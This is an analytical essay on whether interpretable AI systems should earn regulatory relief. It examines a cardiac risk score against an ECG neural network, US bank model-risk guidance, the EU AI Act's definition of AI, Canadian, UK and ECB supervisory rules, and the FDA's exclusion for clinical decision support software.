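# Whether interpretability should earn regulatory relief for high-stakes AI systems

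## The question, the argument and its terms

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a computer model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Some models are simple enough for a nurse to work through with a pencil, while others consist of millions of learned numbers, and the engineers who trained them cannot say what most of those numbers do. Some regulators already demand less proof from a developer when people can see how a system reaches its outputs, and some researchers want the law to favour such systems much more strongly. Whether that is wise depends on how well people can judge a model's safety by understanding how it works.

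### A points score and a neural network

Before an operation, doctors often estimate the risk to the patient's heart with the Revised Cardiac Risk Index. It has six yes-or-no items: a history of ischaemic heart disease; a history of heart failure; a history of stroke or related disease; diabetes that needs insulin; a high level of creatinine in the blood, which suggests weak kidneys; and a high-risk type of operation. Each yes adds one point, and doctors commonly treat two or more points as high risk. The model is short enough to read in full, so a doctor who doubts the total can see which items produced it.

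Harris, Pimpalkar and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Prediction for Non-cardiac Surgery Using the 12-Lead Electrocardiogram*, trained a neural network to do a similar job. Its main input is a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity, stored as 60,000 numbers (5,000 voltages from each of 12 leads). Six blocks of learned filters reduce these to a single probability. The best version also used the patient's age, sex, type of admission, other illnesses and the six items of the index. On records of 37,060 adults from a Boston hospital, it predicted heart attack, stroke or death with an AUC of 0.835, against 0.668 for the index. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who came to harm above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the gain came from using more clinical facts, since the recording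 alone reached 0.717 and a model that used only a list of other illnesses reached 0.773. The combined network still ranked patients far better than the index, but nobody can follow how it reaches its predictions.

Suppose the makers of both now need a regulator's permission. Should the maker of the index have fewer duties because a doctor can read it? Both systems are high-stakes, meaning they are AI systems whose errors can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, money or rights. "AI system" is used broadly here and includes a points score. Both would carry an assurance burden, which is the testing, documentation, review and monitoring that a developer or user must complete to deploy a system lawfully.

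Much of that burden is gathering outcome evidence, which comes from comparing a system's outputs, or the results of using it, with what happens in the world. The AUC figures above are outcome evidence, and they can vary considerably between hospitals. Ouyang, Theurer and colleagues (2022), in *Electrocardiographic Deep Learning for Predicting Post-Procedural Mortality*, reported an AUC of 0.83 for PreOpNet, an earlier network of the same kind, on patients at the Los Angeles hospital where they developed it, and 0.79 and 0.75 in two other health systems. Musa and Musa's (2026) review, *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, lists a later test on 6,098 high-risk surgical patients in Basel, where the AUC fell to 0.707. Another review, *Perioperative risk scores*, faults the original study for comparing PreOpNet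 with the index only on patients from the development hospital, which put the index at a disadvantage.

The readable model needs this kind of evidence too. Harris and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 18 studies in which the index had a median AUC of 0.75, well above what they found for their own patients and mix of outcomes. A doctor could not have worked out which figure to expect by reading the six items.

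### Four forms of relief

Regulatory relief means any reduction in the assurance burden. The most generous form is exclusion from scope, where the rule does not apply to the system and the regulator may never see it. US law, for example, excludes some clinical software if a doctor can independently review the basis of its recommendations. A regulator can also lighten its review before use by accepting a shorter file or a smaller trial, or keep that review unchanged and require fewer audits afterwards.

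The remaining form of relief shifts the burden of justification, and it can do so without removing any tests. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has proposed a rule of this type, under which nobody could deploy an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. The maker of a readable model would not have to justify it against an alternative in this way.

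These forms of relief need very different amounts of support. Exclusion relies almost entirely on the person who reads the model, since no official checks their work. A shifted burden relies on reading much less, because the readable model still undergoes its tests. Someone could favour one and oppose the other. Rudin's statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, argues for her rule and also calls for developers to test high-stakes algorithms carefully and publish the results. Her support for readable models is not evidence that she would exempt them from testing.

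### What counts as interpretable

An intrinsically interpretable model is one that a person can read and follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that no single definition will serve every field, because what helps a reader depends on the subject and on the reader. Her Senate statement gives the example of 2HELPS2B, a points score for the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. Neurologists find it easy to use because they already know how to identify its items in a brain recording, but a layperson might get nothing from it. Similarly, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, write that the weights of a linear regression, a standard example of an interpretable method, will probably mean nothing to someone without training.

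A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Harris and colleagues built such a method for their network. A second model makes small, plausible changes to a patient's heart recording until the network's estimate of risk reaches a chosen level. A doctor can then compare the original and altered recordings to see what changed the estimate.

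Such an account is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually computes. It can match the model's outputs without being faithful. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record and never uses race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data she has worked with, an imitation that predicts arrest for Black defendants could reproduce most of the model's predictions, but it would be a false description of how the model made them.

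People often confuse interpretability with simplicity, which here means having few parts or using a familiar technique. Grady, in *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability*, illustrates the difference with decision trees and random forests. Anyone can follow a decision tree's chain of questions to its end. A random forest is a familiar technique, but it combines up to thousands of these trees, and inspecting any one of them isn't enough to tell what the forest will output.

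Even a short, readable rule may make no sense to people. Selbst and Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), call a model inscrutable when people cannot grasp its rules and nonintuitive when the rules defy intuition. If a lender refused everyone who applied on a Tuesday, applicants could understand the rule but would still want to know why the lender had adopted it.

Disclosure is also different from readability. COMPAS, a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a trade secret, yet Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret it if the company published it. Ouyang and colleagues put all their code for PreOpNet online, so anyone may inspect the network, but inspection will not tell a surgeon why it rates one patient's heart recording as more dangerous than another's. US Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE bill would protect AI developers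 from some lawsuits in return for information about training data and evaluation methods, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. A developer could publish all of that about a network nobody understands, so lawmakers can reward disclosure without getting readability.

### The safety argument for relief

With the terms fixed, the safety case for relief comes down to five premises.

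1. Assurance duties exist to find defects that would harm people.
2. An interpretable model shows its reader the real basis of its outputs.
3. A competent reviewer who sees that basis will find the defects that matter.
4. So a regulator needs less evidence of other kinds to reach the same confidence in the model.
5. Relief would not lead developers to feign interpretability or to give up accuracy that users need.

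If all five hold, a regulator can lighten the burden on interpretable models without reducing safety. Since testing costs money and delays useful tools, the regulator has good reason to do so.

Premise 1 is roughly right but incomplete. Gyevnar and colleagues observe that laws in this area often try both to prevent harm and to settle who is responsible when it happens anyway. A record of who approved a model, and on what grounds, serves the second purpose even if the model turns out to have no defect. The argument therefore gives no reason to drop such duties.

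Premise 2 is true by construction for an intrinsically interpretable model, but for a post-hoc explanation it is true only to the extent that the explanation is faithful. Even seeing "the real basis" doesn't reveal whether the inputs are correct. A reader of the cardiac index can see only how they combine. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person, and Rudin points out that if clerks mistyped 1 percent of them, more than half of all surveys would contain a mistake. Someone would have to check the entries to find these mistakes, because the formula doesn't show them.

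Most of the dispute is about premise 3. In its favour, someone who can read a model could immediately spot some defects that an ordinary accuracy test could miss. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which labels the type of X-ray machine and has no medical content. At a hospital where the label happens to go with illness, relying on it would raise the network's score on an accuracy test. Rudin believes nobody could have overlooked this reliance in an interpretable model. Advocates make a similar claim for research on the internal workings of large models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that each advance improves people's ability to "look inside models and diagnose their problems".

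The evidence for that last claim is mixed. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a language model's internal states could represent the relevant facts almost perfectly while methods that acted on those states still failed to correct the model's errors. It recommends that regulators require empirical evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming that a transparent design will do so. A six-item score is much easier to correct, since anyone can change a line of it. But the advice still applies, because one can measure whether doctors notice a bad line.

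Finding a defect is also different from establishing that there is none. A reviewer who spots the word "portable" has learned something definite, but one who spots nothing may have a sound model or may have missed the problem, and relief depends on telling these apart. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved, even for models whose details are public. The task is far more manageable for an index card. That is a reason to tie any relief to how much a reviewer can take in rather than to a loose label such as "transparent".

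Premise 4, that reading can stand in for testing, holds only if reading finds defects that the tests miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a full set of tests catches 90 percent of serious defects and a reviewer catches half of all serious defects. If the reviewer also catches half of the defects that tests miss, the regulator could accept a cheaper set of tests that catches only 80 percent, because the reviewer would catch half of the remaining 20 percent and 10 percent would slip through as before. But if the reviewer catches only defects that the cheaper tests also catch, 20 percent slip through, and relief has doubled the number of missed defects. A regulator who knows only that reviewers are good at their job can't tell which case applies.

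Premise 5 concerns how developers would respond to an offer of relief. Grady notes that different explanation algorithms can explain the same output differently, and that the provider picks the algorithm. A developer who could avoid a costly trial would have good reason to pick the one that made the model look sensible. Grady also opposes a general interpretability requirement, arguing that performance matters more in systems such as traffic control or speech recognition for emergency services. Rudin replies that readable models perform as well as any others on spreadsheet-style data, but grants that images and speech benefit from very complex models. If both are right, relief would do little harm to accuracy in bail decisions but could do real harm in systems that process sound or images, unless the rule treated the two cases differently.

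### What decision-makers owe people

Another argument for interpretability is that people are owed reasons for decisions about them, apart from any need to find defects. Many people think a lender should give a rejected applicant a reason, whether or not doing so makes its model safer. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes what a system's builders want to know, which is whether it works as intended, from what the applicant wants to know, which is whether the lender is treating her fairly and what she could do differently next time. Gyevnar and colleagues add that if a human official would owe her an explanation, she should still get one when a machine makes the decision.

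Philosophers disagree about how far the right to an explanation extends. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. If they are correct, the case for a duty to explain loses much of its moral support, but the safety argument is independent and remains unaffected.

The EU's AI Act addresses the two concerns in separate articles, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 gives a person who suffers a significant adverse decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The requirements for high-risk systems apply from December 2027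 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to those inside regulated products. Both articles impose duties, and neither reduces a provider's other duties if its model is readable.

The argument that people are owed reasons for decisions about them does not justify such relief either. A lender could truthfully tell every rejected applicant that her income fell below the model's cut-off, yet the cut-off could be in the wrong place and exclude thousands of people who would have repaid. The lender could discover this only from repayment records. It owes applicants a tested model as well as an honest reason, and giving the reason does not remove the obligation to test.

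A readable model makes the duty to explain cheaper to meet, since the lender needs no separate method to work out why the model refused someone. But the duty itself is unchanged, and the lender saves this money without any regulator granting relief.

Giving applicants reasons might also support regulatory relief in another way, because applicants could use the reasons to notice mistakes and complain, and their complaints could reveal defects. This version of the argument replaces the reviewer in premise 3 with the applicant, so it needs evidence that applicants catch the errors that matter.

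## Lighter rules for simple models

Financial supervisors and the European Commission already apply lighter requirements to some models, partly based on simplicity. A simple model may get a shorter review or fall outside the rules altogether. If simple models were reliably understandable, these rules would in effect grant regulatory relief for interpretability. They would also be easy to administer, since an official can count a model's inputs far more quickly than she can find out whether a reviewer has understood the model.

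### The US guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2. Its cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew the old guidance, SR 11-7. The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13.

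The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a copy of the 2011 text, contains the old, wide definition of a model. It covers any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates, even if the inputs are entirely expert judgement. A lender's six-item points score would have counted as a model under this definition.

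The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* now defines a model more narrowly, as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach". The definition no longer mentions mathematical theories. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet. They also exclude deterministic rules, which always give the same output for the same input, if no statistical, economic or financial theory lies behind them. Banks may now be able to drop simple rule-based tools and spreadsheet calculations from their lists of models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

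The agencies do not define "complex", which makes some common tools hard to classify. Suppose an analyst fits a statistical model to repayment records, rounds the weights to whole points and gives loan officers a card to add up. The officers do simple arithmetic, but statistics produced the points, so a bank could argue for either classification. The OCC had separate guidance from 1997 on examining credit scoring models, but rescinded it in the April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

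Among tools that do count as models, regulators expect more effort on the more complex ones. The Federal Reserve distinguishes a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions. Materiality depends on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. A simple model that decides most of a bank's mortgage applications could therefore still get a thorough review, while the bank may do little more than list a complicated model that hardly matters to it and monitor its performance.

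Interpretability plays a role only in validation, the bank's check that a model works and that its limits are known. Part of validation assesses conceptual soundness, the quality of the model's design and of the evidence behind it. The agencies suggest that, for some models, using measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical than examining the underlying theory. Outcome evidence comes from outcomes analysis, a separate part of validation. So a bank can use interpretability in place of a theoretical argument, but the agencies do not offer it as a replacement for outcome evidence. The safety argument depends on a much stronger claim in premise 4, that reading a model can replace some of the testing.

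This guidance is advisory, so regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act if poor management of models breaks the law or leads to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A large bank with a simple model is therefore excused from an expectation rather than a legal duty, and its ordinary risk controls still apply to the model.

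The agencies also left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Readability cannot explain where the agencies drew the line, because the guidance excludes both a spreadsheet sum and a large language model, which is among the least readable systems a bank can use.

Regulators still pay attention to generative AI. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. In November the OCC announced a framework for its examiners, mainly about generative and agentic systems, called *Super Intelligence* (2026) after the term it now uses for AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks may classify risk by the consequences of failure, the agency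 they give a system and the degree of human oversight, instead of by technical sophistication. It points out that a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of nine factors that a bank might weigh under this framework, along with others such as whether a decision is reversible and how it affects customers. The framework imposes no new requirements either. But its payments example is a serious problem for any rule that exempts simple systems, because the April guidance would probably not treat the agent in that example as a model.

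### Logistic regression and the EU's definition of AI

The duties that the EU's AI Act places on AI systems do not apply to software outside its definition of an AI system. To meet the definition, a system must infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, says that the definition should not cover simpler traditional software or rules written solely by people. In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on where that boundary lies, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), and it adopted them in July.

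The hardest question was what to do about logistic regression, a technique that lenders widely use for credit scoring. It multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here p might be the probability that the applicant fails to repay. The x's are facts such as income and existing debt, and the b's are numbers the method learns from past loans. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 5 February, in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, that a dispute between Commission departments over whether the Act should cover this technique had delayed the guidelines.

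The sentence in paragraph 42 of the guidelines has two possible readings. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". On a narrow reading, the excluded system is a tool that speeds up some other calculation, and regression is only an example of such a calculation. The next paragraphs fit this reading. Their examples are machine learning that approximates cloud physics inside a weather model and software that allocates a satellite's bandwidth, and they contrast better computational performance with adjustments to a system's "decision making models".

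On a wide reading, regression itself is outside the Act. Under paragraph 42, "those models" can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and one sign of this is long and established use. That describes credit scoring far better than it describes new satellite software.

But the wide reading conflicts with other parts of the guidelines. Paragraph 46 defines basic data processing as work done without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of a system's life. A credit score built with logistic regression learns its weights from past loans with known outcomes. The European Commission elsewhere calls this supervised learning and treats it as a standard AI technique.

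The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) raised this objection as soon as the guidelines came out. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that logistic regression falls under the Act when an authority uses it to make decisions about people, such as who is eligible for public benefits, and that a technique's age should be irrelevant. Shrishak, an ICCL fellow, makes the same case in *EU's AI Act* (2025). The Commission still kept the disputed passages in the July text.

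The ICCL also objects to paragraph 49, which excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. The Commission has trivial systems in mind, such as one that always predicts a share's average past price. But read literally, the paragraph would also exclude a huge neural network that predicted share prices no better than that average, even though nobody could interpret the network.

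The Commission's appeal to long use has some merit. Lenders have had time to learn how regression goes wrong, and many people know how to check it. But experience with the technique does not give a track record to a score that a lender trained last month on faulty records. The lender can refuse people loans based on that score, just as it can with a newer kind of model.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The question is not yet urgent for lenders, because the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, now start in December 2027. But it already matters for the Act's prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025. One bans certain kinds of social scoring. On the wide reading, an authority could avoid that ban by using logistic regression to produce its score, although other laws might still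 stop it.

### Supervisors that vary the depth of review

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), includes simple models in its rules. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, defines a model broadly enough to include judgemental assumptions as well as statistics and machine learning. Each institution gives each model a risk rating based on factors such as its complexity or autonomy, its purpose, the reliability of its data and its effect on customers. The rating determines how often and how deeply reviewers examine the model, how much documentation it needs and who must approve it.

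An institution may exempt models with negligible risk from most of this work, but it should approve and track the exemptions. It should still record each exempt model's owner, developer and risk rating, so that someone knows the model exists if it later matters more than expected. For a tool that falls outside a legal definition, there may be no such record.

OSFI says a model may need to be explainable, depending on its purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. An interpretable model can meet that need with less effort, but OSFI's guideline doesn't guarantee it a lighter review.

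The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) also covers all types of model that inform business decisions, regardless of technology, at firms permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These firms must classify their models by risk. The consultancy Treliant wrote that the regulator's proposed tiers would grade models by criteria including complexity and interpretability. In the final version, according to Deloitte, firms can choose their own factors for judging complexity, so one bank may give more weight to interpretability than another.

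The European Central Bank (ECB) comes closest to Rudin's proposal, in which the maker of an unreadable model has to justify it. The ECB revised its guide to the internal models banks use to calculate risks and capital in July 2025, and sought to ensure that models using machine learning are adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. A later update keeps both expectations, along with those on documentation, validation and audit, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*. A bank with a simple model doesn't have to justify its complexity, but it still has to validate the model.

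### Where simplicity and understanding come apart

Complexity is a reasonable warning sign, because a model with more parts has more places where a mistake can go unnoticed. But simplifying can introduce mistakes too. The FDIC's copy of the 2011 guidance lists shortcuts, simplifications and approximations among the things that can make a model's outputs unreliable. How well simplicity stands in for interpretability depends on how often the two diverge, and it isn't hard to construct cases where they do.

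A logistic regression with 400 inputs, many of them correlated, uses a familiar technique but has many parts, so it meets only one of the two usual criteria for simplicity. On the wide reading of the EU guidelines, it falls outside the Act, just like a regression with three inputs. Under the US guidance, a bank would have trouble denying that it is complex.

Correlated inputs make a regression's weights hard to interpret. Suppose the inputs include the share of a credit card limit that an applicant used this month and her average share over the past three months. For most people these are nearly equal, so past loan data is little help in deciding how to divide the weight between them. The regression might learn weights of 2 and 0, or 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. For someone who used half her limit throughout, each pair adds 1 to the total.

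The −3 accurately describes the calculation, but it is a poor guide to how borrowers behave, and retraining on slightly different loans could reverse its sign. A reader who sees it might wrongly conclude that heavy borrowing over three months makes people safer borrowers. The choice of weights still matters for unusual applicants. If someone used 90 percent of her limit this month and averaged 60 percent over three months, the three pairs of weights would add 1.8, 1.5 and 2.7 to her score.

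This problem might barely affect the results of an accuracy test, since few past applicants resembled her. A statistician reading the weights could spot it, because large weights with opposite signs on two nearly identical inputs are a known symptom. Here reading can catch a defect that an ordinary test misses, as premise 4 requires. But 400 inputs form 79,800 pairs, and a loan officer with no statistical training would probably not know what to look for. A test that changed one input at a time would also expose the problem, without anyone reading the model.

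A different difficulty is that a long deterministic rulebook can be hard to predict, even when each rule is easy to understand. Suppose a bank's staff have written 3,000 rules over fifteen years for freezing suspicious accounts. Each rule is a plain sentence, and an employee can trace any freeze to the rules that caused it. But just 20 yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways, and a rule someone added last year may cancel an exception that a former colleague wrote long before.

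The bank can use the rulebook to explain why it froze a customer's account, but a reviewer can't use it to predict which innocent customers will have their accounts frozen next. The US guidance excludes the rules if they aren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The EU guidelines are less clear. They exclude fixed rules written by people, but they classify early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though those systems draw conclusions from knowledge that doctors have encoded. Later they mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the expert systems that count as AI.

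The last case is a short score trained to predict the wrong outcome. Suppose a lender wants to know who will fail to repay, but trains a five-item score on which past borrowers its collections department contacted. If the department was quicker to call people in some districts, the score will reflect the department's habits as well as the borrowers' behaviour. Every item may look sensible, and every weight may be small and stable. Anyone could calculate the score by hand and still miss the flaw, because it comes from the records used to train the score.

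Comparing the score with outcomes won't necessarily help either, because the score will look accurate if the lender checks its predictions against the same collections records. Someone has to ask whether the target measures what the lender cares about. Under the FDIC's copy of the 2011 guidance, developers should identify, justify and document any proxies they use in place of the data they really want. OSFI similarly asks institutions to document their use of proxy data. The 2026 US guidance doesn't mention proxies, but it recommends a clear statement of purpose and a critical look at whether the data are relevant. A bank has no reason under that guidance to do either if it decides its five-item score is too simple to be a model.

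## The US exclusion for clinical software that doctors can check

Banking supervisors treat simplicity as a rough guide to how much review a model needs. For some medical software, the US Congress chose to test more directly whether the professional who receives a recommendation can check the basis for it. No other rule ties regulatory relief so closely to a reader's ability to check. The 21st Century Cures Act became law on 13 December 2016, according to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software that meets the section's four criteria is not a medical device, so a developer who concludes that its software qualifies can start selling it without FDA review.

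The section concerns clinical decision support, which is software that helps professionals decide how to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. Examples include drug-interaction warnings, lists of treatment options and risk estimates. On 6 January 2026, the FDA issued guidance explaining how it interprets the criteria, and it reissued the guidance with a minor correction on 29 January. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, reproduces the text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but it shows developers which products the FDA intends to pursue.

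### The four criteria

A product fails the first criterion if its developer intends it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, so a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is not.

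The model's readability makes no difference here. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that examines five successive intervals between heartbeats for a possible irregularity and recommends further tests. A doctor could check the five numbers by hand, but the tool is still a device because five successive intervals form a pattern. The pattern alone would disqualify it from the exclusion, though the FDA also objects that its output is too specific.

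In its guidance, the FDA offers little justification for this beyond noting that such products have been devices for many years. A better reason is that the difficult part of analysing an image usually comes before any readable rule applies. Suppose a program measures a spot on a lung scan and recommends a referral if the spot is wider than eight millimetres. Anyone can follow that rule, but it doesn't show whether the program measured the spot correctly or missed another one. The FDA does let software use a radiologist's written report of a scan, because by then a person has interpreted the image. This reasoning doesn't justify regulation in the example of the five heartbeat intervals, which a doctor could compare with the original trace in a minute. Congress drew the line by type of data, so the exclusion leaves out some tools that doctors could easily check.

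US law therefore already distinguishes between the two methods of estimating heart risk before surgery that Harris and colleagues compared. Their neural network analyses an electrocardiogram, so it is a device even if its explanations are perfectly faithful. Software that adds up the six items of the Revised Cardiac Risk Index uses diagnoses, a laboratory value and the type of operation, so it meets the first criterion. But a large neural network that used only diagnoses and laboratory values would meet it too.

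Under the second criterion, the software must display, analyse or print medical information about the patient or general medical information, such as clinical studies and guidelines. The FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support the relevance of each piece of patient information. It gives the example of a tool that estimates cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the developer adds genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established, the tool becomes a device. This limits developers who use models to find new predictors, because accepted sources will not yet support the relevance of those predictors.

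The third criterion requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, so software that advises patients cannot qualify. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc, a clinical AI company, therefore sought FDA clearance for its product and announced in June 2026 that it had received it. The company describes the product as the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models. Software for professionals must also leave the decision to them. It may rank treatments for an irregular heartbeat, but it generally may not tell the professional to give a particular one.

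The fourth criterion is the one that rewards reviewability. Under the statute, published in GovInfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the software must be intended to enable the professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them. Independent review here means that she checks the basis for a recommendation herself before acting on it. Because the wording concerns what the developer intends, a tool can meet the criterion even if most of the doctors who buy it never check anything.

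Congress let the FDA bring an excluded function back under its control if the agency finds that using the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In making that finding, the FDA must consider, among other factors, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice. It must publish the finding and its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and then issue a final order. But makers of excluded software do not have to file the injury reports that device makers do, so the FDA would need to learn of the danger in some other way.

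### What the doctor must be able to review

The FDA recommends that developers give professionals four kinds of information, although they may use another approach if it also makes independent review possible.

The developer should identify the software's purpose, the professionals it is for and the patients it covers. The FDA does not extend the exclusion to software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice.

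The developer should also list the inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data need to be. A doctor who knows that a tool uses the latest creatinine result can notice that her patient's result is three months old.

The longest part of the recommendation is that the developer should explain in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm. The explanation should cover the general approach, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning. It should describe the data well enough for the doctor to judge whether they represent her patients and whether the developer followed good practice, such as keeping validation data separate from development data. It should also give the results of the clinical studies that validated the algorithm, so that she can see its likely performance and limits, including groups of patients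 in whom it is untested or its accuracy varies widely.

Finally, the software should show the doctor relevant facts about the patient, including any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected. The FDA adds that she will understand a recommendation better if she can see how the software applied its logic to this patient, for example by matching the patient's results to a guideline's conditions.

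These recommendations apply regardless of the software's complexity or whether it is proprietary, and they do not require an intrinsically interpretable model. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) tells clinicians that people often call the requirement a "glass box", but a developer could meet much of it with good documentation for an opaque model. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says more carefully that the more the software is a black box to professionals, the greater the risk that the FDA will consider it a device.

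The maker of an opaque model would probably need a post-hoc explanation to show which facts about a patient mattered. The guidance includes no test of whether such an explanation is faithful to the model, so a plausible but false list of influential facts might satisfy both the developer and the doctor.

The FDA's reading also differs from premise 4 of the safety argument, in which understanding a model replaces some testing. The FDA still expects outcome evidence, but the developer presents it to the doctor instead of the agency. Its reading sets no minimum level of accuracy. A developer could disclose that its tool performs poorly in older patients, still meet the fourth criterion, and leave each doctor to decide what to do about it.

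### Tools that pass and tools that fail

The FDA illustrates the fourth criterion with a tool for end-stage kidney disease. The tool takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic information from a patient's record and lists treatment options that follow practice guidelines. The developer names the guidelines, which contain enough information about the studies behind them. For each patient, the tool shows how the patient's details match the conditions for each option and whether any expected information is missing from the record. The decision is not urgent, and the FDA expects a kidney specialist to have the time and training to understand the guidelines.

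This tool qualifies because the specialist could have consulted the same guidelines herself and can check the software with the knowledge she already uses in her work. If it lists a treatment whose conditions her patient does not meet, she can see the mismatch.

A tool for following up mammograms fails. It reads a patient's record, including the radiologist's latest report, and lists options for what to do next. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and gives a summary of its performance, based on how many cancers doctors later detected with further imaging and biopsies. The decision isn't urgent here either, and the labelling clearly states what the tool is for. The FDA nevertheless classifies it as a device, for three reasons:

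- The developer does not adequately disclose which parts of the record and the report the tool considers.
- The doctor cannot tell whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, so she cannot judge whether the results apply to her patients.
- The doctor receives no information about the key variables that influenced the recommendation.

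These reasons all concern what the doctor knows rather than how well the tool works. With fuller labelling and a list of key variables, the same algorithm might qualify for the exclusion without becoming more accurate. A less accurate tool with better documentation could avoid review while this one still requires it.

Two further examples show that similar tools can be classified differently. One tool ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer by searching a database of clinical studies, and another ranks approved treatments for depression in the same way. The cancer tool qualifies for the exclusion because it gives the doctor the full study reports and a brief summary of each one's strength, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression tool omits the full reports, the closest matches and the warnings, so it is a device.

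The FDA gives the example of software that analyses a patient's information and raises an alarm if it detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Documentation cannot qualify this software for the exclusion, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. A three-item sepsis score that every nurse knew by heart would be disqualified for the same reasons if a program used it to sound an alarm. Here the FDA recognises that a person may be able to understand a model in general and still have no time to question its recommendation for a particular patient.

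### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, dealt with time pressure under the third criterion. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) lists four conditions that software had to meet: give information and options specific to a patient or condition, avoid any specific output or directive, not support time-critical decisions, and not replace or direct the professional's judgement. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains that the FDA had dropped its 2019 draft's test of whether software "drives" or merely "informs" care, and argues that part of the new reading was narrower than Congress intended.

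The urgency test drew particular criticism because the word "urgency" does not appear in the statute. In BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson called the test one of several additions that went beyond the law and restricted both developers and doctors.

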